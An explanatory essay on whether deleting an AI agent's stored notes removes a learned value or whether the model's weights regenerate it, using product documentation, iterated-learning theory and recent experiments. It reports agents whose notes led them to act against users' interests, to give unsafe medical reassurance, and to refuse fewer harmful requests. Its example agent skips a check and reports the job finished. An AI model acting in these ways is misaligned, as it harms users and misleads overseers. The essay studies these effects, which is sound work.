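# Does deleting an AI agent's stored notes remove a value, or do the weights write it back?

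## What are an agent's notes, and what would it mean for a value to live in them?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps, such as searching for something, reading the results, and editing a file. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so the model alone keeps nothing from one session to the next. Many developers therefore give their agents notes, which are text that the software stores outside the weights and adds to the model's input later.

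OpenAI added notes of this sort to ChatGPT in February 2024. The software developer Simon Willison found the mechanism very simple when he examined it at the time. The model wrote entries to a tool called "bio", and they appeared in later conversations. Users could read the saved entries and delete them one at a time. Coding agents and personal agents that handle people's email and calendars now keep notes too, and some notes are now diaries, lessons from past work or descriptions of the agent's own character.

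Editing notes is also an easy way to correct an agent, since most users cannot retrain a model but can delete a line of text. If an agent has come to favour the wrong things, a user would naturally try deleting the line that expresses the preference. Whether this works depends on whether the line caused the preference or only recorded it.

### The read and write loop

A session starts with an empty context, which is all the text the model has before it when it responds. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source agent framework, calls this "a fundamental limitation" for an agent meant to serve the same person for months. It adopts the usual remedy of keeping a memory outside the context and loading selected parts when a task begins. The software loads some notes, a user or a schedule supplies a task, and the model acts, writing new notes during or after the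 work. The model reads those notes in the next session.

A little notation helps later. Number the sessions $t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ Let $\theta$ be the weights, $M_t$ the store of notes at the start of session $t$, and $x_t$ everything that arrives from outside during the session (tasks, files, web pages, the user's remarks). Then:

- Reading: $c_t = R(M_t, x_t)$. The reading rule $R$ picks the notes that enter the context.
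- Acting: $y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t, x_t)$. The model produces its behaviour $y_t$ with some randomness, so two runs from the same start can differ.
- Writing: $M_{t+1} = W_\theta(M_t, x_t, y_t)$. The writing rule $W$ turns the session into an updated store.

The weights have no time index because they stay fixed. (According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models where a personal account's settings allow it, so a note can affect the weights of a different, future model.) The subscript on $W$ matters because in most of these products the model itself decides what to note, so the weights enter the loop twice, once when the agent acts and again when it writes.

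*Rethinking Memory in AI*, a survey by Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), distinguishes parametric memory, which is stored in the weights, from contextual memory, which is stored outside them. It represents forgetting as $M_{t+\Delta t} = \mathrm{Forget}(M_t, F)$, where $F$ is the content to suppress. For notes this means deleting or filtering text, while for weights it takes unlearning, which changes the parameters. Even a complete wipe, which deletes all of an agent's notes and sets $M_t = \varnothing$, leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged.

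A completely wiped agent is therefore the same system as a newly installed one with the same weights and surrounding software. The model's prior is what it tends to do or write in that state.

Real agents have more complicated rules for reading and writing notes than two letters can represent. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that in Claude Code, a coding agent, the software starts every session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, always loads a small set of curated files and uses search to find the rest. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* gives the search score as relevance times importance times a recency factor with a half-life of 30 days. A 90-day-old note therefore scores an eighth as much as an equally relevant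 and important note from today.

OpenClaw's agent appends observations to a daily note as it works. A scheduled background pass called "dreaming" then ranks the candidates, ordinary code removes those from untrusted sources, and a model merges the rest into the long-term file, `MEMORY.md`. The software also marks any text that came from memory and never extracts it again as a new memory. This prevents a note from being copied directly, but its content might still return indirectly if the note changes what the agent does and the agent then records what it did.

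Products also differ in when they load notes. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a guide to the Hermes agent, tells users to restart the session after an edit because the software assembles the context only at the start. OpenClaw refreshes its curated files at every turn. Its pages disagree on whether recent daily notes load automatically. The architecture page says they are available only through search, while *Memory overview* says today's and yesterday's notes load automatically after a reset. Anyone who deletes a note and watches for a change needs to know which loading rule applies.

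### Kinds of notes and who controls them

User facts are the most familiar kind of note. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, saves them as separate topics, such as the user's role, the people they work with, or a changed deadline. Users can open each topic in the settings and correct or delete it. They can also reset the whole memory, which they cannot undo. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the owner of a company account cannot view or edit an employee's individual memories, but the company's data exports include them. The owner can also switch memory off for the whole organisation, which deletes everyone's entries at once. The audit log does not cover individual edits, so a firm cannot use it to find out when a particular line was removed.

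The writing rule for these notes, $W$, changed in August 2026. Claude had been summarising conversations after they ended, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude now adds topics during the chat. A maker can thus change $W$ through the software while the weights stay the same, which complicates comparing an agent's notes from before and after the change.

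Lessons record what an agent found out while working. Claude Code keeps its lessons, such as build commands, debugging insights and habits it infers from the user's corrections, in a folder on the user's machine. The files are plain text, so anyone with access to the folder can read, edit or delete them, and the agent rewrites them as it works. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets developers set up much the same arrangement for their own agents. Claude can create, update and delete the files, so the model itself may delete a note.

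Summaries compress many conversations into a short text. One example is ChatGPT's memory summary, which users can correct by typing into it, or delete and turn memory off. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references but doesn't delete the original source. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so users can't treat it as a complete list of what ChatGPT remembers.

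If an agent's notes hold values at all, the most likely place is the self-description file, which tells the agent who it is. OpenClaw's software loads a file called `SOUL.md` in every session. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from a research group that has run several such agents, lists the file's contents as personality, values and communication style. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes lines such as "Have opinions" and a rule to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. Users can edit the file in OpenClaw's control panel or, as OpenClaw suggests in its personality guide, ask the agent to rewrite it. The agent may also revise the file unprompted, and the template's only condition is that it tell the user. However, OpenClaw's architecture page reserves "workspace instruction files" for human authors without naming `SOUL.md`, so it is not entirely clear who the makers think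 may write there.

Developers have sometimes hidden their systems' notes from users. Mikhail Parakhin recalled, in a remark that Willison quoted in 2025, that the first plan for Microsoft's Bing was to show users their profiles. The team hid them after people took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". OpenClaw, by contrast, promises "no hidden state", since every memory is a file that the user can open. That is a fair description of what the agent has picked up in use, but it doesn't cover tendencies that came from training, which users can't read in a file.

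### A value, as opposed to a fact, a skill or an instruction

Take an agent that works for a small company, mostly writing code, whose notes contain the line "Speed matters more than checking." Suppose that the same notes contain three other lines:

- The full test suite takes forty minutes.
- To test only the files that changed, run this command.
- Skip the full test suite for the website until Friday.

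These are a fact, a skill and an instruction, and all of them concern speed. Suppose the company now gives the agent a new job, reconciling a month of invoices. The test suite and the command are irrelevant there, and the instruction covers only the website. But an agent that favours speed over checking will still add up the columns once, skip the comparison with the bank statement and report that it has finished. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A value is a disposition to favour certain outcomes, and it carries over to new tasks, as the preference for speed does here.

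Makers draw similar distinctions when they tell users where to store notes. Anthropic recommends keeping facts and standing rules in one file and moving multi-step procedures into separate "skills", while in OpenClaw, operating rules belong in `AGENTS.md` and voice and stance in `SOUL.md`. But the file a note is stored in doesn't determine how the note affects the agent's behaviour. "Maria likes quick answers" is a fact about Maria, and an agent could hurry for her and still check everything for her colleagues. It could also generalise from Maria and hurry for everyone, in which case the fact about her would have started to work as a value.

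A sentence in the notes that states a value can also have very little effect on the agent. Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model reads them and usually tries to follow them, but isn't guaranteed to. OpenClaw, citing the PrefEval benchmark, adds that after a handful of turns models stop applying a preference that is merely present in the context. Conversely, notes can encourage a value that none of them states. Thirty lessons that each record a shortcut that worked may push an agent towards haste even though none mentions speed as a goal, and the value is then harder to delete because no single line contains it.

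The value is better defined by behaviour than by wording. Let $b(\theta, M)$ be the share of unfamiliar tasks in which an agent with weights $\theta$ and notes $M$ skips a check that it had time to make. The value lives in the notes to the extent that $b(\theta, M)$ is higher than $b(\theta, \varnothing)$, the same agent's rate without the notes. "Lives in" is shorthand, because notes have an effect only when a model reads them and acts on them.

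### Three hypotheses about where the value is

The numbers in this example are invented. With its notes, the agent skips the check in 60 out of 100 unfamiliar tasks. A model with no leaning towards speed would skip it in 5, because any model occasionally misses a step.

The value could be in the notes, the weights or both. If it is in the notes, the weights are neutral on speed and checking, and the agent hurries because it reads that it should. If it is in the weights, the line in the notes is just the agent's description of what it was going to do anyway. If it is in both, the weights produce a weak tendency that the notes strengthen. Suppose that with an empty store the agent skips the check in 12 tasks out of 100. Most of those go well, since most work contains no serious error, and the agent writes down that a quick pass was enough. In the next session it reads this, skips a few more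 checks and records more successes of the same kind.

| Hypothesis | Skipped checks per 100 tasks, just after a wipe | Many sessions later, with no copies left and nobody teaching it again |
|---|---|---|
| The notes carry the value | Falls to about 5 | Stays at about 5, and the fresh notes do not favour speed |
| The weights carry the value | Stays at about 60 | Stays at about 60, whether or not the fresh notes mention speed |
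| The weights supply a weak tendency that the notes strengthen | Falls to about 12 | Climbs back towards 60 as fresh notes accumulate |

A real agent could easily fall between these pure cases. How fast the climb is, and whether it is complete, depends on how strongly each session's notes influence the next.

The middle column is less informative than it looks. A developer who wipes the notes and then runs twenty test tasks should expect one skipped check if the weights are neutral, and two or three if they contain the weak tendency. A single batch of twenty is too small to tell these apart. Either result would be a large improvement on the dozen skipped checks before the wipe, but it would rule out only the hypothesis that the weights carry the whole value. The developer could easily conclude from it that the deletion had worked.

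### Three ways a deleted disposition can return

Suppose the developer concludes this, and a month later the agent is skipping checks again and its notes contain a new line that puts fast delivery first. The return alone does not show that the weights were responsible, because it could have happened in at least three ways.

One way a deleted note can return is through residue, meaning whatever the deletion missed, such as a summary, a copy, a backup or an old conversation. OpenAI says that turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves past chats in place, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. Those new memories would come from old text that was never deleted.

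The developer may also be seeing relearning, in which the same users, tasks or feedback teach the agent the disposition again. Perhaps the manager complains whenever a job takes more than ten minutes but never mentions mistakes. Claude Code's automatic notes are meant to record lessons from corrections, and an agent that concluded from a month of such complaints that speed comes first would have read its situation correctly. It could have written the same line even if its weights were neutral.

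Regeneration happens when a disposition returns because the weights produce it again and the agent writes it into new notes. In such a case, no written copy of the disposition has survived, nobody has mentioned time, and the tasks give no more reason to hurry than to check, but the agent still starts cutting corners and advising itself to do so.

The writing rule, $M_{t+1} = W_\theta(M_t, x_t, y_t)$, shows why only regeneration places the value in the weights. The behaviour $y_t$ comes from the notes, the outside input and the weights, so the new line about speed must also come from one or more of these. Residue means that the old content was still in $M_t$, or came back through $x_t$ in an old file or chat. Relearning means that $x_t$ supplied the lesson afresh. Regeneration means that the store was empty and the inputs did not favour speed, so the line must have come from $\theta$. This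 assumes that the fixed text around the model is also neutral. If the standing prompt for writing notes includes an instruction to record ways of saving time, that instruction remains after the notes are wiped, and any line it produces counts as residue.

Relearning and regeneration can both contribute to the same note. For example, a user writes "thanks, that was quick", and a model with a slight leaning towards speed records a lesson about working fast, while a neutral model records nothing. Both the remark and the weights contributed to that note. A value's return to the notes after deletion is therefore evidence about the weights only to the extent that a neutral model, given the same remarks and tasks, would not have written it.

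## What does theory predict after the notes are deleted?

Whether and how soon a deleted note comes back depends on two chances. Let $a$ be the chance that the agent has written the note by the end of a session that started without it. Let $b$ be the chance that the note is gone by the end of a session that started with it, perhaps because the agent overwrote it or merged it into a vaguer line. (This $b$ is a single number, unlike the behavioural rate $b(\theta, M)$ above.) Suppose for now that both chances are the same in every session and that the deletion left no residue.

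### A note that is either there or not

Write $p_t$ for the probability that the note is present $t$ sessions after the deletion. It can be present one session later for two reasons: it was there and survived, or it was missing and the agent wrote it. So

$$p_{t+1} = (1-b)\,p_t + a\,(1-p_t) = a + (1-a-b)\,p_t.$$

The probability stops changing at the level $p^*$ that solves $p^* = a + (1-a-b)\,p^*$, which is $p^* = a/(a+b)$. Subtracting this equation from the one above gives $p_{t+1} - p^* = (1-a-b)(p_t - p^*)$, so each session multiplies the remaining gap by $1-a-b$. The deletion sets $p_0 = 0$, and therefore

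$$p_t = \frac{a}{a+b}\left(1-(1-a-b)^t\right).$$

Here are three cases with invented numbers.

| Chance of writing and of losing the note | After 1 session | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$, any $b$ above 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $a = 0.02$, $b = 0.02$ | 2% | 9% | 17% | 28% | 50% |
| $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.05$ | 20% | 61% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

The note never returns in the first case, and in the third it usually returns within a week of daily use. The second case is most likely to mislead a developer, because a check after ten sessions will probably find nothing, even though half of such agents will have the note in the long run.

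The same equation gives the effect of the deletion. If nobody had deleted the note, $p_0$ would have been 1, so after $t$ sessions the agents with and without the deletion differ by exactly $(1-a-b)^t$. After ten sessions, the difference is 66 percentage points in the second case but only 6 in the third, where the deletion has almost no effect left.

Repeatedly wiping the store makes the note present less often, but only while the wipes continue, because wiping doesn't change $a$. If the developer wipes the store every five sessions in the third case, the note is present just before each wipe about 61% of the time. Averaged over the five sessions, the agent starts with the note 31% of the time, compared with 80% without wipes. Even wiping after every session would not change how the agent behaves with an empty store. In the earlier example, the agent skipped 12 checks per 100 tasks with an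 empty store, compared with 60 when the note was present.

### Splitting the chance of return

The number $a$ combines relearning and regeneration. To separate them, let $a_{\text{env}}$ be the chance that a neutral model would write the note in the same environment, and let $a_{\text{weights}}$ be the rest:

$$a = a_{\text{env}} + a_{\text{weights}}.$$

In the third case, where $a = 0.2$, the environment might contribute 0.15 and the weights 0.05, or the reverse. The two agents have identical curves after a wipe, so watching the note return can't distinguish them unless the environment changes. For example, the manager might stop complaining about slow work, which would remove the environment's contribution. The probability that the note is back after ten sessions would then be 33% if the weights contribute 0.05 and 67% if they contribute 0.15.

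This calculation assumes that the two parts add, which may not be true. The lesson prompted by "thanks, that was quick" counts towards the weights by this definition, but it would stop appearing if the thanks stopped. The split therefore describes a model in a particular environment. Estimating either part requires controlled runs that start from an empty store, because a log of one agent's notes is not enough.

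### Why a chain of learners ends at its prior

So far $a$ and $b$ could be anything. Under fairly strict assumptions, a result from the study of language evolution relates them to the model's prior. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, considered a chain of learners in which each one hears only what the previous one said. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible language, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the data it hears. The result is called the posterior. The learner then picks a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability and produces data for the next learner. If all the learners share a prior, the probability that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

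The proof is short. Let $P(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $P(d \mid h)$ the chance that a learner who holds $h$ produces the data $d$. Suppose that some learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The next learner then sees $d$ with probability $P(d) = \sum_h P(d \mid h)P(h)$ and adopts hypothesis $i$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d \frac{P(d \mid i)\,P(i)}{P(d)}\,P(d) = P(i)\sum_d P(d \mid i) = P(i).$$

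The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the last sum is 1 because the learner must produce some data. So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. The chain reaches the prior from any starting point if it can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other and does not go round in a fixed cycle. This is a standard fact about Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Informally, the first learner's data enter the chain once and their influence fades, while the prior influences every learner afresh.

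The two-state model is the simplest example. Let one hypothesis be "hurry", with prior probability $\alpha$, and the other "check". Working through the sums gives $a = \alpha K$ and $b = (1-\alpha)K$, where

$$K = \sum_d \frac{P(d \mid \text{hurry})\,P(d \mid \text{check})}{P(d)}$$

measures how easily the next learner could mistake the output of one hypothesis for that of the other. It is 0 if the two never produce the same data and 1 if they always do so equally often. The long-run level $a/(a+b)$ is then just $\alpha$, and $K$ sets the speed. The third case in the table corresponds to a prior of 80% with $K = 0.25$, and the second to a prior of 50% with $K = 0.04$. Longer and clearer notes make $K$ smaller, which slows the return but leaves its endpoint where it was. Griffiths and Kalish saw the same pattern in simulations with 260 artificial languages: when each learner heard more utterances,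 a language lasted longer in the chain, but over thousands of steps the languages still appeared about as often as the prior implied.

### From learners to sessions

For an agent, each learner corresponds to a session, the data to the notes one session leaves for the next, and the hypothesis to the disposition the agent acts on. Assuming a shared prior looks safe because the same weights run every session. Ferdinand and Perfors (2020), in *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, note that under some assumptions the same mathematics applies when one learner learns repeatedly from its own earlier output, and that the prior is then trivially shared.

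Successive learners no longer share a prior if the maker replaces the model while the notes stay. Ferdinand and Perfors cite earlier work in which learners with more extreme priors distorted a chain of learners with different priors. In their own experiments, people learned to sort ten shells under two labels, either from their own previous answers (single-person chains) or from another person's (mixed chains). About 19% of the 1,024 possible ways of sorting appeared in the single-person chains, and about 9% in the mixed chains. Some of this gap arose because there were twice as many single-person chains, but the mixed chains also showed less variety on a measure that corrects for this. An agent that has run on several models in a year may be closer to the mixed chains.

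The theorem's "prior" is also broader than the weights. Griffiths and Kalish warn against reading it as innate, because it includes everything that affects how easily a learner comes to hold a hypothesis. For an agent, that means the standing prompt and the tools as well as the weights, so a value that returns after the notes are deleted could come from the agent's instructions.

If a completely wiped agent satisfies all the assumptions, its rate of hurrying does not climb after the wipe. With no notes to learn from, its first session samples directly from the prior, which is the distribution the chain was converging to. If the prior chance of hurrying is 12%, then across many wiped copies 12% hurry in the first session and 12% in the fiftieth. The two-state model misses this because it treats an empty store like any other store that lacks the note. A Bayesian learner would distinguish them,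 because ten lessons about careful work are evidence against hurrying, whereas an empty file is no evidence either way. A climb like the one in the earlier example, from 12 skipped checks to 60, therefore needs something that the theorem leaves out.

Good notes are lost in the same way as bad ones. If a user replaces the line about speed with "always check", a chain of this kind loses that instruction at a rate set by $K$, until the agent is only as careful as its prior would make it. A rule that the software protects from rewriting isn't lost this way, because the agent reads the original wording each time.

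### Reading out a model's priors

If such chains end at the prior, running one shows what the prior is. Psychologists first did this with people. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tried it on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*. They repeatedly hid a randomly chosen word in a sentence and had the model fill it in, which produced sentences typical of the model. Words' frequency ranks in these sentences correlated at 0.75 with their ranks in BERT's training text.

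Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, came closer to the situation of an agent with notes by keeping the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 fixed and changing only what it read. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds per task, with the model's randomness setting at 1, and estimated that the chains settled after one to eleven rounds. The resulting distributions closely resembled those psychologists had obtained from people.

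They also checked whether a prior obtained in this way predicted the model's other answers. For judgements about whether a protein activates a gene, it did slightly better than assuming all causal strengths are equally likely (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). For proteins that block a gene, the correlation improved more, from 0.72 to 0.79, although the typical error was marginally larger. These results offer modest support, and they concern estimates of quantities, not values. The procedure also differs importantly from an agent's note-taking, because the experimenters' code generated the data for each new round from a known formula, while an agent writes its own notes and may emphasise, distort or omit anything.

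### Agents that pick the likeliest answer

The theorem requires learners who sample hypotheses. A learner who always picks the most probable one can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, if the languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make errors 5% of the time, samplers with a 60% prior for one language end up speaking it 60% of the time. By the same paper's formula, learners who pick the most probable language speak it about 95% of the time, for any prior between 50% and 95%. We can then tell from the final distribution which language the learners favour, but almost nothing about how strongly. This could explain how an agent's slight preference for speed grows into a habit, but not a rise from 12% to 60%, because picking the most probable option makes an unlikely option even rarer.

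Language models may not sample in the required sense even when their randomness setting is well above zero. In Zhu and Griffiths's experiment, GPT-4's coin estimates piled up at the extremes, as if the model had a prior that coins always land heads or always land tails. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered a different explanation. Suppose the model has no prior about coins and repeats the proportion it has just seen, so that 3 heads in 10 flips become a 30% chance of heads for each of the next 10. The count then varies randomly until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. A chain that starts at 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. The starting value and chance can therefore produce a result that looks like a prior.

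Cui and Yu varied the starting value to see whether the endpoint moved. In the coin task, it moved for GPT-4o mini, closely matching the copying account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same place from every starting value. GPT-4o kept ending at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. In the lifespan task, all six models behaved as the sampling account predicts, so the same model can sample in one task and copy in another. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, and the models they tested all date from 2024.

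Deletion is more effective when an agent copies its notes faithfully, without reinterpreting them, because the agent then stays in the state the notes put it in and the developer's edit lasts. The same thing happens in Griffiths and Kalish's two-language model when $a = b = 0$. Both states are then what they call sinks, so the chain never leaves the state it starts in.

### Fresh evidence in each session

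Real sessions also bring new tasks, test results and complaints, whereas the learners in the theorem learn only from each other. Beppu and Griffiths studied the effect of this difference in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (2009), using mathematical analysis and experiments with people. They varied whether learners also observed the world and what they received from their predecessor. Knowledge built up over generations when learners could pass on how plausible they found the different hypotheses, but watching what earlier learners did was not enough.

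The content of the notes matters because it determines how much evidence carries over between sessions. Suppose the prior odds favour hurrying over checking by 4 to 1, and each session's tasks provide 2-to-1 evidence for checking. If the agent records its updated odds and the next session continues from them, the odds of hurrying fall to 2 to 1 after one session, to even after two, and to 1 to 8 after five, which is an 11% chance of hurrying. If nothing carries over, each session starts at 4 to 1 and ends at 2 to 1, so the agent hurries 67% of the time however many sessions it runs. Notes that record only what the agent did would usually produce a result between these two.

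In this example, a complete wipe makes the agent worse because it deletes five sessions of evidence that had counteracted a hasty prior. The agent returns to the prior odds of 4 to 1. Deleting notes helps only when they are worse than the prior.

Selecting notes by their results can also change the endpoint. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, applied iterated learning to models that train on their own output. In each of ten generations they retrained the same original model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. Without any filter, a measure of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on tasks such as answering questions sustained the structure, while keeping a random 70% did not. The study retrained models rather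 than having them take notes, but an agent that keeps only the lessons that worked applies a similar filter. If rushed jobs usually go well, that filter will favour lessons about rushing.

### Notes that reinforce themselves

An agent often reads notes from many earlier sessions at once, whereas the theorem assumes that each learner learns from only one predecessor. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) showed that when learners learn from several earlier learners, the prior alone does not determine the distribution they converge on. Thirty lessons in favour of speed may also look like thirty separate findings, even though the agent wrote most of them after reading earlier ones.

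Reinforcement of this kind can create two stable levels. Let $s$ be the share of an agent's lessons that favour speed. Suppose the software loads three lessons at random in each session and the agent follows the majority. The chance that at least two of the three favour speed is $3s^2 - 2s^3$. Suppose also that the agent writes a new speed lesson 95% of the time after a majority for speed and 5% of the time otherwise. The chance that its next lesson favours speed is then

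$$f(s) = 0.05 + 0.90\,(3s^2 - 2s^3).$$

As new lessons replace old ones, the share rises when $f(s)$ is above $s$ and falls when $f(s)$ is below $s$. The two are equal at about 6%, 50% and 94%. The 6% and 94% levels are stable, because the share returns to them after a small disturbance, and 50% is the tipping point between them.

Suppose speed lessons make up 94% of an agent's store, and a developer deletes enough of them to reduce their share to 60%. The share then climbs back to 94%. If the developer had reduced it to 40%, it would have fallen to 6% without further deletions and stayed there. A single large enough deletion can therefore have a lasting effect even though the prior is not zero.

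The outcome also depends on the weights. If the chance of an unprompted speed lesson rises from 5% to 15%, the lower level no longer exists (it disappears at about 12%), and the share climbs to 94% even after the developer has deleted every speed lesson. The climb is slow, taking about 30 sessions to reach 20% and about 130 to pass half if each session replaces a tenth of the lessons. These figures are invented, and whether a real agent's notes reinforce each other this strongly is an empirical question. But on this account, a model with a weak tendency can produce the full climb that the iterated learning theorem rules out.

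The curve describes averages, and chance matters more in a small store. A run of unusual sessions can push an agent past the tipping point in either direction, so the effect of any deletion eventually fades, though this may take longer than anyone uses the agent. Yamakoshi and colleagues had this problem with BERT, whose chains sometimes repeated the same sentence for 5,000 rounds, so they added a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of restarting from a blank sentence. Wiping an agent's notes completely carries a different risk, because no lessons about checking remain to counter a bad one. If the first new lesson is to put speed first, the agent will have only that lesson to read in the next session.

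## When does removing the notes remove the behaviour?

The model in the last section assumed that an agent behaves differently when a note is present. Experimenters can check this by running the same agent with and without its notes and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. The difference is how much of the behaviour deleting the notes removes, at least at first. In the published experiments, it ranges from all of the behaviour to no measurable amount.

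### Behaviour that disappears with the notes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 case histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. Each history listed past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. Leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the employer, in more than 60% of the cases. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths. Without the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer.

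For any one model, zero in 40 cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%, so the tests could have missed a weak tendency in the weights. Leaving the histories in place but telling the agent to treat them as reference only lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, a much smaller improvement than removing them produced.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, looked for a less direct effect. The agent's notes described a user's private habits, which were irrelevant to its professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose a checking mode before it merges a large product catalogue. If the notes make it choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive", the habit has affected unrelated work.

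Their benchmark has 105 such scenarios, three for each pairing of five traits (impatience and thrift, for example) with seven professional fields. Each model made the same tool call with no notes, with five or six neutral notes about the user's life, and with a matching set that showed the trait. The researchers measured the share of important settings that shifted towards a worse value than the model chose without notes. Across eight models, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait notes and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones, so merely having notes explains little of the shift.

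These rates are worst cases, because an AI model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the attempt that produced the most. Some of the drift also came from shared wording, such as a note containing the word "quick" and a setting with the same name. When the researchers swapped in notes about the same trait from other scenarios, without this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The rate without notes is zero by definition, because the scoring counts only departures from the choice a model makes without notes. It therefore doesn't count any carelessness the model already shows without them.

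The problem also occurs with real tools. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10% as having the vulnerable kind of setting. The researchers then produced drift with 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested and 3 of the 50 unflagged ones.

They also examined the activations of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, just before it filled in a critical setting. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. The trait notes shifted them in the same direction as an explicit instruction to act on the trait. This helps explain why the effect can vanish as soon as the notes are deleted. The model computes its activations afresh from the text it is given, so a deleted note cannot shift them directly.

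### Behaviour that only becomes rarer

Notes about ordinary, harmless work can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and summarise its strategies in notes. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it had any notes and 54.4% with them. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

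In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents. The agents first did harmless tasks, on test websites or in a simulated household, and stored what they had learned. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of these tasks that an agent carried out. With notes from a fixed set of past tasks, this rate rose by between 2 and 14 percentage points in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

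A longer prompt can itself change how a model responds, so the content of the notes might not have been responsible. To test this, the researchers removed the notes and lengthened the standing instructions to fill the same space. The table shows attack success rates on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, for agents that wrote notes as they worked.

| Model | Before any notes | With notes | Longer instructions instead of notes |
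|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Claude's five extra tasks could be due to chance, but the rates for all five models moved in the same direction in both steps. The rates return almost to where they started, which is well above zero. GPT-4o would still carry out more than a third of the harmful tasks without its notes, because most of this behaviour never depended on them.

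The control differs slightly from simply deleting the notes, because the longer instructions contained extra details and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. In the household tests, Claude's rate fell from 36.8% with notes to 26.8% with the longer instructions, below its starting rate of 30.1%. Qwen3-235B's rate also fell below its starting level.

Annotators then read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the notes supplied steps for completing tasks, and the agent followed them when it should have refused. In a minority, the notes had only fixed formatting errors that had kept the agent from completing the task. On the household benchmark, this was the main cause in 39% of the changed cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 27% for GPT-4o. In these cases, the agent had apparently been willing to do the harmful task all along.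 Deleting the notes would make it safer only by bringing back the formatting errors, without removing that willingness.

### Deleting a single technique

The comparisons so far gave an agent either a whole set of notes or none. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of knowledge from notes that agents had written for themselves. They placed each of 13 agents alone on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave it no task. Every hour for thirty hours, the software restarted the session and put the objects back, but the agent kept its files. The two main files were a log of events and a collection of knowledge and techniques.

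All 13 agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same unchanged weights, so any lasting difference between them had to come through their files, which recorded what each had happened to try.

Throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. The designers built this into the island without telling the agents, and almost all 13 discovered it independently. It matters for a later test, in which an agent has an hour to build as many five-block towers as it can. Twelve cubes are enough for two towers. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, and the best built 16. Two of 13 new agents with the same weights and empty notes did so, and the best built six.

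The researchers then erased every mention of the technique from both of Agent 2's memory files. They ran the edited and intact versions five times each on four goals. The intact agent built six towers on average and the edited one built two, the most that the original cubes allow. The other three goals were to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire (the island's highest point), to throw a block onto it as fast as possible, and to build the tallest single column. The edited agent's scores on these did not change, so the deletion seems to have removed very little besides the technique.

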